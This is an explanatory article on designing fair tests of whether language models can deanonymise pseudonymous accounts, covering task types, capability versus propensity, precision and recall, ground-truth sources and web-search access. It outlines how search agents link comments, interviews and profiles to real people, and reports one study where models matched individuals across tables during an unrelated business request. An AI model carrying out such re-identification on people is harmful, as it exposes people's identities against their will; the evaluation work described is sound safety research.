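# How to design a fair test of whether a language model can deanonymise accounts

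## What does it mean to deanonymise an account, and why do tests of it disagree?

Deanonymisation, also called re-identification, means linking anonymous or pseudonymous writing to a specific person, or to another account that the same person runs. A pseudonymous account, such as an ordinary Reddit account, has a persistent username that does not state who owns it. The owners of such accounts stayed unidentified mostly because finding them took so much work. An investigator could often work out a name from details such as an employer, a home town and an unusual hobby, but this took hours, and few people were worth the effort. Automating the work was practical only where the data came in neat tables, as with the film ratings in the Netflix Prize attack of the 2000s.

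Large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can read and write ordinary prose, remove much of that cost. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) paid between one and four dollars for each attempt by a model that could search the web. Several teams have since measured how often such attempts succeed, and their results differ widely. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports success on 3.4% of 1,250 interview transcripts, while Lermen and colleagues report 67% of 338 accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Some of that gap comes from the teams using different models, but a good deal of it comes from the tests themselves, because the teams set different tasks, gave the models different help and divided the number of successes by different totals.

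### Four tasks under one name

To most people, deanonymising an account means identifying the person behind it. Lermen and colleagues tested this by giving their system a summary of a Hacker News user's posts, with the names and links removed, and asking who the user was. The corresponding harm is doxxing, which means exposing someone's identity against their will.

A stalker, by contrast, knows who his victim is and wants to find the account she keeps under a pseudonym. To simulate this search, Lermen and colleagues took profiles from LinkedIn, where people post their careers under their own names, and looked for the same people among about 89,000 active Hacker News users.

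Sometimes neither of the accounts being linked carries a real name. An attacker may want to link an abandoned account to the one that replaced it, or to collect what one person has written in several places. Lermen and colleagues tested this by splitting individual Reddit users' histories in two and checking whether their system could match the halves. A correct match gives the attacker more information about the person but may not reveal their name.

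The remaining task is to name the author or username behind a single text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed models one peer review, short story, research paper or Reddit comment at a time and asked who wrote it. The model has perhaps a few hundred words to go on, whereas the other tasks may supply years of posts. The answer required also depends on the kind of text. Desai and colleagues accepted any one of a research paper's co-authors, but for a Reddit comment they wanted the username. A correct username does not reveal who the writer is, but it does lead to everything else the account has posted.

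A success rate on one of these tasks is weak evidence of the success rate on the others. An attacker can also chain the tasks, going from a stray comment to a username and then from the username to a person. The chain fails if either step fails, so if each step works half the time and the steps are independent, the chain works a quarter of the time.

An older, related research field distinguishes two tasks. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) defines *authorship attribution* as picking the most likely author of a text from a set of candidates, while *authorship verification* is deciding whether a given author wrote a given text. Researchers in that field usually study writing style, so they try to prevent the subject matter from revealing the author. Lermen and colleagues instead use what people say as their main evidence. A model could therefore be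 bad at recognising style and still be good at identifying people.

All four tasks differ from guessing attributes such as age, occupation or city, though such guessing is often a step on the way. A summary of Lermen and colleagues' work, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization*, describes a model that infers where someone lives and what they do, then searches for the person. But the search can fail even when the inferences are correct. Suppose a model works out that a writer is a woman in her thirties in a city of one million people. If half the residents are women and one in eight of those is in her thirties, about 60,000 people fit the description, and the model has not identified the writer. Tests of deanonymisation therefore give no credit for a good description. Wen and Li classify such answers separately, as "generic". Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak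 Cues to Real Identities*, also do not count a coarse profile or a shortened list of candidates in their open-ended cases.

### What a model can do, and what it does when asked

Evaluators of AI systems distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do when pushed to do its best, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do in response to an ordinary request. According to the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, testers must draw out a dangerous capability to know that it exists, and must separately study propensity to know how likely the system is to use it.

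Ko and colleagues held the data fixed and changed only the request. Each case has two small invented tables of ten records each, one anonymised and one not, with exactly one person in both. In one condition the user asks an innocent business question, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more. In another the user asks the model to find anyone who appears in both tables. On the business question, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the person in 8 of 60 cases and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 in 46. When the user asked for the match outright, GPT-5 found it in 51 cases and Claude 4.5 in 55.

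A tester who ran only the business question would report that one model links people nearly six times as often as the other, while one who ran only the direct request would call them about equal. Both would be right about what they had measured. The result for the business question is open to some doubt, because Ko and colleagues designed every task to need both tables, and a careful analyst might well match records while doing such a job. The tables are also far tidier than data on the internet. Neither point affects the contrast between the requests, since the tables were the same throughout.

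Measuring capability requires *elicitation*, the work testers do to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, surrounding software, thinking time and repeated attempts. More elicitation generally raises the score, so a capability result is a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model fails to name anyone, it may be unable to, or the testers may not have found a way to get it to do so. The *Singapore Consensus* says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Heavy elicitation is a mistake in a propensity test because it replaces the ordinary behaviour that the tester set out to observe. If a report gives a percentage without stating whether it measures capability or propensity, the reader cannot tell a model that cannot find people from one that can but usually doesn't.

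Voudouris (2026) has a more basic objection to single percentages. He regards capabilities and propensities as dispositions, like the fragility of glass. We measure fragility by the force needed to break an object, rather than by the share of dropped objects that broke. On this view, a tester should report how success changes as accounts get harder to identify. Lermen and colleagues report one such result. They matched the two halves of Reddit users' accounts by the films discussed in them, with the system set so that 90% of its answers were right. It found 3.1% of users whose halves had one film in common and 48.1% of those whose halves had ten or more. An average over all users would mostly reflect how many people in the sample talked a lot about films.

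### With a list of candidates or without one

In a closed-world test, the model must choose its answer from a fixed list of candidates. In an open-world test there is no list, and the answer could be anyone. A random guess is right half the time with two candidates but only once in ten thousand with ten thousand, so the label "closed-world" is not very informative without the number of candidates.

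An open-world test does not have to involve the web. Desai and colleagues call their task open-world because they supply no list of candidates, but their models had no search tool and could use only what they had learned in training. Lermen and colleagues' system also had no list, but it could search the web, so the two tests measure different things even though both are called open-world.

Closed-world tests often also guarantee that the right answer is on the list. In most of their matching experiments, Lermen and colleagues made sure that every account had a true match among the candidates. A real attacker has no such guarantee. The person behind a username may have no public trace, and then the only good answer is to name nobody. The share of targets that have a correct match available is the *base rate*, written π. It is 1 in a test where every target has a match and may be close to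 0 in an attack on accounts picked at random.

### One result, three percentages

Scoring a test requires three more terms. An *abstention* is a response in which the model names nobody. *Precision* is the share of the names the model gives that are correct. *Recall* is the share of findable targets that the model correctly names.

An invented test has 100 accounts. The owner can be found for 60 of them but not for the other 40, so π is 0.6. The model names an owner for 30 accounts and abstains on the other 70. Of the 30 names, 24 are right and 6 are wrong. Three testers write up these results.

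| Tester | Calculation | Reported result | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 of 60 | 40% | Recall: how many of the findable owners the model found |
| B | 24 of 100 | 24% | How many of all the accounts the model exposed |
| C | 24 of 30 | 80% | Precision: how far to trust a name once the model gives it |

None of the testers has made a mistake. A user wondering whether to worry about an old account needs something like B's figure, provided the 100 accounts resemble hers. Someone the model has named, perhaps wrongly, would care more about C's. Tester A's figure is the best guide to the model's skill, but it depends on knowing how many owners were findable (here, 60). Designers of a closed-world test know this number because they built the list, but on the open web they can only estimate it.

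Changing the instructions can change these numbers even when the model stays the same. Suppose the testers forbid abstention, and the model adds 70 guesses to its 30 names, of which 3 are right. Recall rises from 40% to 45%, since the model has now found 27 of the 60, but precision falls from 80% to 27%. Desai and colleagues use a similar arrangement, asking the model for a best answer even when it is unsure. Lermen and colleagues let their system abstain, and count precision only over the names it gives.

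The same divergence appears in real data. Anthropic has published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and Lermen and colleagues ran their system on the 33 who had talked about their past research. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the answers, but the researchers judged that the system named 9 scientists correctly and 2 wrongly. It refused or abstained in the other 22 cases. By that count, it correctly identified 27% of the 33 scientists it was tested on, 7% of all 125, and 82% of the 11 it named (its precision).

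Other teams score their tests differently. Wen and Li built 822 synthetic interviews around real people and compute recall over all 822, including any that reveal too little for anyone to identify the person. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, try to recognise chatbot users from their prompts. They report success at a fixed *false acceptance rate*, the rate at which the system wrongly matches people who are not in its records to someone who is. In the invented test, if 4 of the 6 wrong names were given to the 40 accounts with no findable owner, that rate would be 4 in 40, or 10%. Pham and colleagues also count a user as re-identified once the system has correctly linked at least one of that user's conversations, which is easier than linking them all.

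### Three meanings of "fair"

People who call a test fair may mean that every model gets the same accounts, tools and chances. They may mean that the test matches what a real attacker would do, so that the score predicts what would happen to real accounts. Or they may mean that another team could repeat the test and get the same result. The *Singapore Consensus* finds that AI risk measurement has poor repeatability and that its results often don't carry over well from the test to the real world.

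It is hard to test every model under the same conditions. Wen and Li gave every search-enabled model the same search service and the same limit of ten searches per transcript. They also wanted to force each model to search at least once, but three models did not support that setting in their thinking modes, so searching remained optional for those three.

A real attacker picks a model and adapts everything to it. Suppose testers do the same and spend a month building a *scaffold*, the software around a model that splits the task into steps and gives the model tools, adjusting it whenever model X fails. X then finds 45 of the 60 findable owners, and model Y, put into the same scaffold, finds 25. The 45 is a realistic estimate of what a determined attacker could do with X, but comparing it with Y's 25 is unfair, because Y might have found 50 after a month of adjustments of its own. A bare prompt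 would have treated the two models more evenly, but the testers would have learned much less about the danger from either. An attacker may also use more than one model. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, they used one company's model to pick a candidate from a shortlist and another company's to check the choice, so the resulting score measures the combination.

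Realistic tests are also harder to repeat. An attacker would search the live web, which changes from week to week. Researchers also have to consider what they can responsibly publish. Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent, exact prompts and tool configurations to prevent misuse, which is a good reason, but nobody else can rerun the experiment exactly as they did. Wen and Li are withholding their transcripts and the names behind them, but they are designing a hosted service where other researchers could test models under controlled access. Teams could then compare models on the same 822 interviews without receiving a list of targets, although the pages those interviews draw on will keep changing, and newer models may have been trained on more of them.

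## How can testers know the right answer without exposing anyone?

To mark a model's guess, a tester has to know who owns the account. The tester usually doesn't know this for a truly pseudonymous account, and finding out would unmask someone who chose to stay hidden. Lermen and colleagues left such accounts on Hacker News and Reddit alone for ethical reasons. Researchers therefore take their *ground truth*, the known correct answers, from people who differ in some way from the pseudonymous users they are worried about. They have five main ways to do this, and the choice can change a model's score by tens of percentage points.

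### Accounts that named their owner

Some people who post under a username also say who they are. Lermen and colleagues chose their 338 Hacker News users because each had linked to a LinkedIn profile in their public bio. The researchers used that link to establish each user's identity, and had a language model remove anything that directly identified the user from the summary of their posts.

They removed any detail that would bring up the account's owner in a web search, including personal websites, blogs, social media handles and code repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers publish their work. They replaced the name of a project the user had founded with a generic description. They kept institutions, locations, ages, hobbies and programming tools, because each of these fits too many people to identify the owner. They also kept colleagues' names, because searching for one would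 bring up the colleague rather than the owner.

The resulting answers are very reliable because the owners supplied them, and nobody loses a secret when the model succeeds. The list of answers can still be incomplete. In their larger matching experiment, which started from 987 LinkedIn profiles, the researchers found that eight profiles belonged to people with more than one Hacker News account. They found four further accounts from evidence such as matching names and companies. If they had missed these, they would have marked some correct answers as wrong.

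The main bias is towards overstating how often a model can identify people. People who link to their LinkedIn profile have little reason to be careful about what else they say. Stripping removes the link but leaves a description drawn from years of comments by someone who didn't mind being recognised. Lermen and colleagues say these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

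They also tried their web-searching agent on two small groups of Reddit users. It identified 13 of 25 people (52%) on academic forums whose usernames revealed their real names. It also identified 9 of 36 people (25%) who had posted their LinkedIn address on a careers forum for software engineers while asking for comments on their CVs. The researchers suggest that the careers group was harder because, once direct identifiers were removed, many members' posts only discussed software engineering in general terms. Results therefore depend heavily on who is in the sample. The same approach identified 25% of this group and 67% of the Hacker News group, although everyone in both had disclosed their identity.

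### One history cut in two

Few people link their accounts so openly, which limits the size of such a test. Lermen and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting Reddit users' histories in two. The tester knows that the two halves match without learning who the user is. The test can include almost any active user, even those who have never disclosed anything, so the sample no longer consists only of people who were willing to be identified.

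In one version, the researchers split each person's posts by community. They took 9,781 people who had posted during 2024 both in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, such as the forum for horror films. They reduced each half to a list of film reviews, each with a title, an estimated rating and a date. They kept only users whose halves had at least one film in common, and nearly half of those users had exactly one film in common. At 90% precision, the system matched 8.5% of the users.

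In the other version, they split each user's comments by time. They deleted a year of comments around the split so that the system could not match the halves through a news story or a passing problem that came up in both. To qualify, a user needed at least three years between first and last comment and at least 100 comments on each side of the gap. The system had to match 5,000 earlier halves to their later halves in a pool of 10,000. At the same 90% precision, the strongest version of the system matched 67% of them.

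Both tests used the same site and pools of almost the same size, and every user had a match. The researchers used somewhat different models and ways of ranking the answers, but the most likely reason for most of the gap is that the system had a few opinions about films in one test and a hundred or more comments on any subject in the other.

Splitting an account by time probably makes the task too easy. The writer wasn't trying to keep the two halves apart, so the same city, job and hobbies appear in both. Someone who opens a second account to get away from the first may avoid exactly those subjects. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that a person's official and pseudonymous accounts might differ more than two halves of one account do. The minimum of 200 comments also makes the task easier, since it excludes anyone who opens an account, posts a dozen times and leaves. The film test is too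 hard in one respect, because a real attacker would use more than film reviews.

### Records that the tester holds

Some organisations, such as conferences that use peer review, know who wrote the anonymous texts in their files. Desai and colleagues used reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Such records give testers exact answers, and if the texts have never been online, a model is unlikely to have been trained on them. The writers also expected to stay anonymous, unlike the Hacker News users.

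The bias comes from who appears in the files. A reviewer at a scientific conference has normally published papers on the subject of the review, which a model can search for a match. A warehouse worker who complains about his manager on a staff feedback form has no such papers. A high score on the reviews would therefore be weak evidence that the model could identify people from feedback forms.

Private records also carry a risk that self-disclosed accounts do not. The writers gave their opinions in confidence, and whoever compares the model's guesses with the records learns who said what, even if the researchers never publish a name. Testers can limit this exposure by asking the organisation that holds the records to mark the guesses and return only the totals. They must also decide whether they can send confidential texts to a company that runs a commercial model. Stricter confidentiality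 makes the result harder for anyone else to check.

### Invented interviews with real people

Wen and Li wanted texts that resembled confidential interviews but had known answers. They started with r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people say who they are and invite questions. They collected the web addresses people gave in their posts and kept the 822 people who had at least one page that still loaded and contained usable details. A language model then used those pages to list each person's attributes, from specific names to broad descriptions of their work.

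Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, turned each list into an invented interview about how the person uses AI at work. Every interview follows the same eight questions, which Wen and Li derived from ten real interviews published by Anthropic. They told the model to hint at direct identifiers rather than state them, and to leave out any attribute that would sound forced.

Two further models checked each transcript for a wrong occupation, an exposed identifier or a factual contradiction. If either model flagged a transcript, a person reviewed it. Reviewers decided whether to remove a name based on the speaker's connection to it. They removed the name of a company the speaker had founded and the title of a film the speaker had directed, but could keep a company's name if the speaker only worked there. Wen and Li also removed all personal names, including those of the speaker's colleagues, which Lermen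 et al. had kept.

To test whether their invented interviews passed for real, Wen and Li mixed 50 of them with 50 real ones and asked 30 people to judge ten each. The judges were right 49.3% of the time, about what they would have achieved by guessing. They took the interviewee for a real person in 103 of 150 judgments on real interviews and in 105 of 150 on invented ones. The invented interviews evidently sound human, but a model's success depends on how much identifying detail a text contains, and Wen and Li didn't ask the judges about that.

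Wen and Li separately used a language model to check whether each extracted attribute appeared in the finished interview. They found that 30.8% were stated outright, 21.6% were conveyed indirectly, and 47.6% did not appear. Coverage also varied by occupation, from 44% of attributes for journalists to 25% for actors and politicians, perhaps because a list of acting credits seldom comes up in a conversation about using AI at work. A model may therefore fail to name an actor because the interview contained too little information, which lowers the score.

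Other features make identification easier. Everyone in the sample has pages on the public web and has at some point invited strangers to ask them questions. The true details in an interview come from those same pages, so a model that searches well could find them. A real interviewee would also mention things that aren't on any website.

The mix of occupations also affects the score. Journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors and actors make up 57% of the 822. Counting only high-confidence answers, the models identified 51% of the professors on average and 6% of the actors. Replacing some professors with actors would therefore lower the overall score even if the models stayed the same. Wen and Li warn against reading their figures as an estimate for the general population.

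### Checking the guesses by hand

The remaining method is to let the model guess first and then judge whether the guess is right. Researchers have done this repeatedly with the Anthropic Interviewer transcripts, 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published without names in December 2025. The interviews are with 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs.

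In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) began with the scientists, whom the interviewer had asked to describe a recent research project. Li used one model to pick out the 24 who seemed to be discussing published work, and another to search for each publication and rate its confidence in the match. The second model gave seven matches its top rating. Li compared the methods, results, timeline and team in each of the seven publications with those in the interview, and accepted six matches. In the seventh case, the model had found earlier papers by an overlapping group of authors, and the project itself was probably still under review.

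Each match in this study links an interview to a publication. Some of the six publications were theses, which have a single author, so the match identifies the interviewee. When a paper has several authors, the match only narrows the candidates to that group.

Lermen and colleagues' agent gave names for 11 of 33 scientists. The researchers checked these names and rejected two because the interview contradicted the academic's profile. By their own judgment, they found 50% more matches than Li, but they also attempted more interviews, so the two success rates are nearly equal.

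Two later passes covered all 1,250 transcripts. Wen and Li checked their matches by repeating the search. In a first run, their model gave a confident answer for 124 transcripts, but in 60 of these it had found Anthropic's dataset rather than a person, and in three it had found a business. They reran the 60 and added 11 more candidates to the remaining 61. They ran the search up to four times on each transcript and accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs, at least twice with high confidence. They ended with 43 cases, including one from a separate method that never asked the model to identify anyone.

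Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, needed identifiable interviews to test a method of anonymising text. They kept 53 cases in which verifiable evidence pointed to one person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors, and experts reviewed the matches. An interview could therefore count towards the 53 even if nobody knew which of a paper's five co-authors had given it.

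| Study | Transcripts tried | Cases kept | Share | What the researchers required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists | 6 | 25% | Detailed agreement between interview and publication |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists | 9 | 27% | A named academic whose profile did not contradict the interview |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% | The same person in at least three of four runs, twice with high confidence |
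| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | 53 | 4.2% | Evidence for one person or a small set, reviewed by experts |

The number of cases rises down the table while the percentage falls, mainly because the earlier studies' percentages were based only on scientists who had talked about their research. Out of all 125 scientists, the six cases are 5% and the nine are 7%.

None of the four requirements establishes that a match is right. A model may misread a clue in the same way on every run, so repetition filters out lucky guesses better than consistent mistakes. A person who checks the match has usually seen the model's argument for it first and may be too easily persuaded. These errors would make the count too high. Recall is also unknown, because nobody knows how many of the interviewees could be found.

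Some matches are easier to check than others. Wen and Li confirmed only three people from the 125 creative interviews, but a higher share of the scientists. Published papers make scientists easier to find, but they also give a checker more to compare a match against.

This method also comes closest to doing the harm it measures, because the researchers put probable names to real people who had spoken frankly. Li notes that some of the scientists doubted their own technical skills and others criticised colleagues. Within a day of the release, Li wrote to Anthropic with some examples for it to verify. According to Li, the company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That reply addresses consent, not whether the names were right. Anthropic, or whoever recruited the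 participants, may be able to settle the question by checking the guesses privately and publishing how many were right.

### Do the results carry over to people who hide?

Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate how many people an attacker would find. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary accounts, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often there. They conclude that when their system names someone, the name is likely to be right whatever the setting.

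Caution about the number of people found is surely justified. The best available evidence comes from experiments in which software altered existing texts, much as a careful writer might have done beforehand. Wen and Li took 143 of their interviews, each of which at least one model had solved, and measured the average success rate of 12 model set-ups. It was 75.1% on the original text and 62.0% when they masked the remaining names of people, places and organisations. When they replaced true details with plausible false ones, it fell to 34.2%, although they had changed less than 1% of the characters. For 44 of the 143 interviews, no model found the person any longer. Some models, however, attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and still named the right person.

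Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 53 real interviews. After standard software had masked the names, three attacking models could still identify the interviewee in 26 to 40 of the interviews. After the most thorough rewriting that left the text readable, the models identified the interviewee in none to seven.

Hiding can therefore work very well, but these experiments probably overstate how well it works in practice. The software that inserted false details had a list of the subject's true ones, and the most thorough rewriting drew on a record of how a search agent had identified the interviewee. Someone writing under a pseudonym has to guess which remark will give them away. The identification rate for such people should fall somewhere between the rates for the original and altered text, but none of these studies shows where.

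The claim about wrong guesses is harder to judge. Lermen and colleagues tried essentially the same agent on four groups, and it gave a wrong name for 7% of the Hacker News users, 20% of the Reddit academics, 3% of the careers group and 6% of the scientists. These differences suggest that the rate depends on who the targets are, but the three smaller groups contain only 25 to 36 people each, so much of the variation could be chance. Wrong guesses may also be more common for people who hide their identity, because someone who changes their home town and profession may end up with a description that fits somebody else.

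Even if the rate of wrong names carried over exactly to people who hide their identity, the agent's answers might not be reliable. Among the 338 Hacker News users, the agent gave 226 right names and 25 wrong ones, a precision of 90%. If people who hide were ten times harder to find, it would give about 23 right names and the same 25 wrong ones, so more than half of its answers would be wrong.

A stricter system stays much more accurate. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts at 99% precision, they correctly identified 45% of the users, with fewer than one wrong match per 200 users. After the same tenfold drop, about 91% of the matches would still be right. Their argument therefore holds for a system that almost never guesses wrongly, but not for the agent behind the 67% figure.

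A direct test would need people who try to hide their identity. Owners of pseudonymous accounts could volunteer them and give their names to a third party, who would check the model's guesses. The people with most to lose would probably not volunteer, but the sample would include some who had tried to stay anonymous. It would be easier to improve tests that use accounts that named their owner. If archived copies of a bio show when the identifying link appeared, testers can use only the comments from before that date, when the user may have been more guarded.

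### Identifiers left in the text

Any test that strips identifying details from real accounts can fail in a simpler way, by leaving some of them in. A user may mention their own website in a comment or sign off with a nickname they use everywhere. If the stripping program misses it, the model needs only one search to identify the user, and the tester records a success that anybody with a search engine could have matched.

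How much this matters depends on how many descriptions kept such an identifier. If one in ten of the 338 Hacker News descriptions had kept one, and the agent had solved all of those, its success rate on the clean descriptions would be 63% instead of 67%. If three in ten had kept one, it would be 53%.

Auditors first need to separate leftover identifiers, which identify an account's owner on their own, from legitimate clues. An employer, a city and an unusual hobby may together identify someone, and the test is meant to measure skill at finding people through such combinations. Whether a borderline detail counts as a leftover depends on the tester's rule for what to strip. A colleague's name identifies only the colleague, as Lermen and colleagues say, but it may also lead to a staff page that lists the whole team. A tester who keeps such names sets an easier task than one who removes them,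 so two scores are hard to compare unless both teams publish their rules.

The easiest audit is a keyword search. The testers know each answer, so they can list the owner's name, username, web address, projects and published titles, and have a program search for them in the exact text that the model will receive. The list should include variants of the name. Wen and Li compiled nicknames, initials and alternative name orders for each person to mark the models' answers, and the same list could be used to check the transcripts. A keyword search will miss descriptions that identify someone without using any of the listed terms, such as a paraphrased book title. To catch those, an auditor can paste the most distinctive phrases into an ordinary search engine and see whether the owner appears among the first results.

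A second team can catch identifiers that the first has stopped noticing. Some of its members should have the answers and look for anything in the text that points to them. Others should have only the stripped text and a time limit, and should mark the words that led them to a name. Wen and Li used a partial version of this process, sending a transcript for human review if either of two models flagged it. This is the safer rule because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to read, while a missed identifier corrupts the score. Reviewers from outside the project would also have no stake in the result.

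Testers can also measure how far a score depends on names by masking every remaining name and running the test again. In the experiment on 143 interviews, this lowered the models' scores by 13 percentage points on average. The drop overstates the problem, because masking removes fair clues such as a home city along with any leftover identifiers, but a much larger drop would be a warning. The models' search records can help explain the drop. If a successful run began with a search for a single odd phrase, that phrase was probably an identifier. To improve anonymisation, Wen and Li used a model to read such records and mark the words in each interview that had identified the person. An auditor could use the same marks to find leftover identifiers.

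Stripping can also go too far. If the testers delete every employer and project, the remaining description may fit thousands of people, and the model would then fail because of their editing. The second team should flag these cases too, and finish all its flagging before anyone reveals which targets the model named. Auditors who know the results will search the successes harder than the failures, and removing only what they find there would push the score too low. The testers can then report the result with and without the flagged targets.

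## Should the model be allowed to search the web?

Testers can give the model only the text it must attribute, add a fixed collection of documents, or let it search the live web. The same model can score far higher with one kind of access than with another, so a success rate means little unless the tester states which kind the model had.

### Three kinds of access

A model without tools has only the text and its *parametric knowledge*, which is what it learned in training. Testing it this way shows which people it can recognise without searching. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of 15,136 conference reviews and the username behind 31% of 1,258 Reddit comments. On Reddit, it did much better with frequent posters. It identified the writer of 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year,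 and 2% of comments by people who had been inactive there. A low score is weak evidence that people the model can't recognise are safe from identification, because an attacker can give it a search engine.

To build a fixed collection, testers save a set of documents in advance and let the model search only those. This measures how well the model finds and recognises a person when the evidence is available, under conditions that another team can recreate. Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to a fixed set of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, so they could add or remove parts of their system and see how the results changed. Ranking accounts by similarity alone found 4.4% of the matches at 99% precision. When language models then reasoned about the top candidates, the share found rose to 45.1%. The researchers could not analyse their web-searching agent in this way, because they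 could not separate its contribution from that of the search engine it used.

Limiting the search to a fixed collection does not stop the model from using what it remembers from training. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models were trained on Hacker News and Reddit, so a model may recognise an account in the collection as well as reason about it.

Testing on the live web shows what an attacker could do today with a particular model and search service. This comes closest to measuring the harm people worry about, but the score reflects the model, the search service and the state of the web all at once.

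Testers should normally report at least two of the three. Nobody can tell from a live-web score alone whether the model looked a person up or used information from its training data, and the difference affects how people can protect themselves. Taking down a revealing web page can stop a model that depends on search, but not one that learned the page's contents in training.

### How much search adds

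The most detailed evidence comes from Wen and Li, who ran nine models in 15 configurations on their 822 invented interviews with real people. Eleven configurations could search, all through a commercial service called Tavily, with 15 web addresses per search. When a model reached the limit of ten searches, the software prompted it to answer from what it had found.

The five best configurations identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the interviewees. Two of the five were Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which are *open-weight* models, meaning that anyone can download and run them.

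Wen and Li also ran four models without search. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, still identified between 15% and 28% of the interviewees from memory. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model, identified 2.8%. Search added roughly 20 percentage points or more for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, but a tester who blocked it would still have found a serious risk.

Removing search also affected the models' confidence ratings. Kimi K3 gave a name with high confidence for 39.4% of interviews when it could search and 12.3% when it could not. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the share fell from 35.2% to 5.6%. The proportion of these high-confidence names that were correct changed by at most 2.8 points for either model, but among the names to which DeepSeek-V4 Flash gave its top confidence rating, it fell from 99% to 55%.

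Some of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's apparent gain from search may come from making more guesses. Wen and Li counted a response as correct if any of the names in it was right, and the model offered 2,087 candidates with search but only 440 without.

### Finding a name or confirming one

A model may find a name by searching the web, or it may already have a name in mind and search to check it. To distinguish the two, Wen and Li recorded when the target's name first appeared in the search results and when the model first put it in a query. They called a case *discovery* if the name appeared in the results before the model searched for it, and *corroboration* if the model searched for it first. They also counted a case as corroboration if the name first appeared in a query and in the results during the same round, because a model can send several queries in a round before it sees any of that round's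 results. In the remaining correct cases, the model never searched for the name.

Wen and Li then checked the labels by running Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash again, without search, on the interviews the models had solved in each way.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Corroboration, as a share of all interviews | 22.4% | 20.9% |
| Corroboration cases still correct without search | 81% | 80% |
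| Discovery, as a share of all interviews | 19.1% | 20.8% |
| Discovery cases still correct without search | 25% | 18% |

The large difference in survival rates is good evidence that the models knew most of the names in the corroboration cases, because both kinds of case would have survived at about the same rate if the labels had been meaningless. In about 90% of the corroboration cases, the name was already in the model's first round of queries, before it had seen any results.

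The labels are still imperfect for individual cases. About a fifth of the corroboration cases failed without search, perhaps because the model had several candidates and needed the web to choose between them, or because its answers vary from run to run. Some discovery cases still succeeded without search, so the model could have recalled the name but happened to search by description first. The order of events shows how the model reached the name in one run, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model could have reached it another way.

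The figures in the table imply that these two models would have made about half of their identifications without search. The other three top configurations, two Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest thinking setting, relied much more on the web, with three to five discovery cases for every corroboration case. All five scored within 1.3 points of one another with search, so those scores alone don't show this difference. Wen and Li did not run the Gemini models or GPT-5.6 Terra without search, so how much those models could have recalled is unknown.

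### When the name appears in the results

Once the target's name appeared in a search result, the models gave the right answer in 91.2% of cases. The rate was above 88% for every configuration except Llama-4 Maverick, at 80.2%. The models had much more trouble getting the name to appear. The best configuration did so in only 53.3% of interviews, and the weakest ones in fewer than 30%.

The 91.2% probably overstates how well a model can pick an unfamiliar person out of a page of results. If a model already has a candidate and searches for that name, the results will contain it, and the model would probably have given it as the answer anyway. When a model searched for the target by name, it ended with the right answer more than 99% of the time. A better measure would leave out every case in which the model searched for the name before it appeared in any results.

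Even so, the gap between 53.3% and 91.2% suggests that models fail mostly because they never receive the right page. Two equally capable models could therefore get very different scores if one had a better search engine.

### Giving every model the same search

Testers often let each model use its own developer's search tool. Li and colleagues did this when they tested ways of anonymising interviews. Their GPT models used OpenAI's web search, their Gemini model used Google Search or another service, Exa, and none had a fixed limit on the number of searches. This does little harm to their main result, because they were comparing anonymising methods and ran every attacking model against each one. But a ranking of the three attackers based on their figures would compare combinations of a model and a search engine, rather than the models alone.

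A shared search service removes this problem. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of 12 research agents on 203 everyday and professional tasks, gave every agent the same search service and the same program for reading web pages. But a model may work best with the search tool its developer built for it, so a shared service could understate what an attacker would get from the ordinary product. A tester with enough money can run the test with each kind of search and report the results separately.

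Teams that use a fixed collection of documents should also report how the model searched it, as well as which documents it contained. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) compares two ways of searching the same unchanging collection. In one, the model sends queries to an index that ranks the documents. In the other, it has no index and looks through the files with command-line tools. Two teams could therefore use identical documents and still set their models different tasks.

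Models can also differ in whether they have to search. Wen and Li could not force three of the models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) to search, but these evidently searched anyway. They averaged between 3.0 and 4.9 rounds per interview, counting the final answer as a round, compared with exactly one when they had no search tool. Three of the configurations that had to search averaged 2.0 rounds, which is consistent with searching once because it was required and then answering. Those three might have searched less, and scored lower, if searching had been optional. Testers can deal with this by reporting how many targets each model never searched for.

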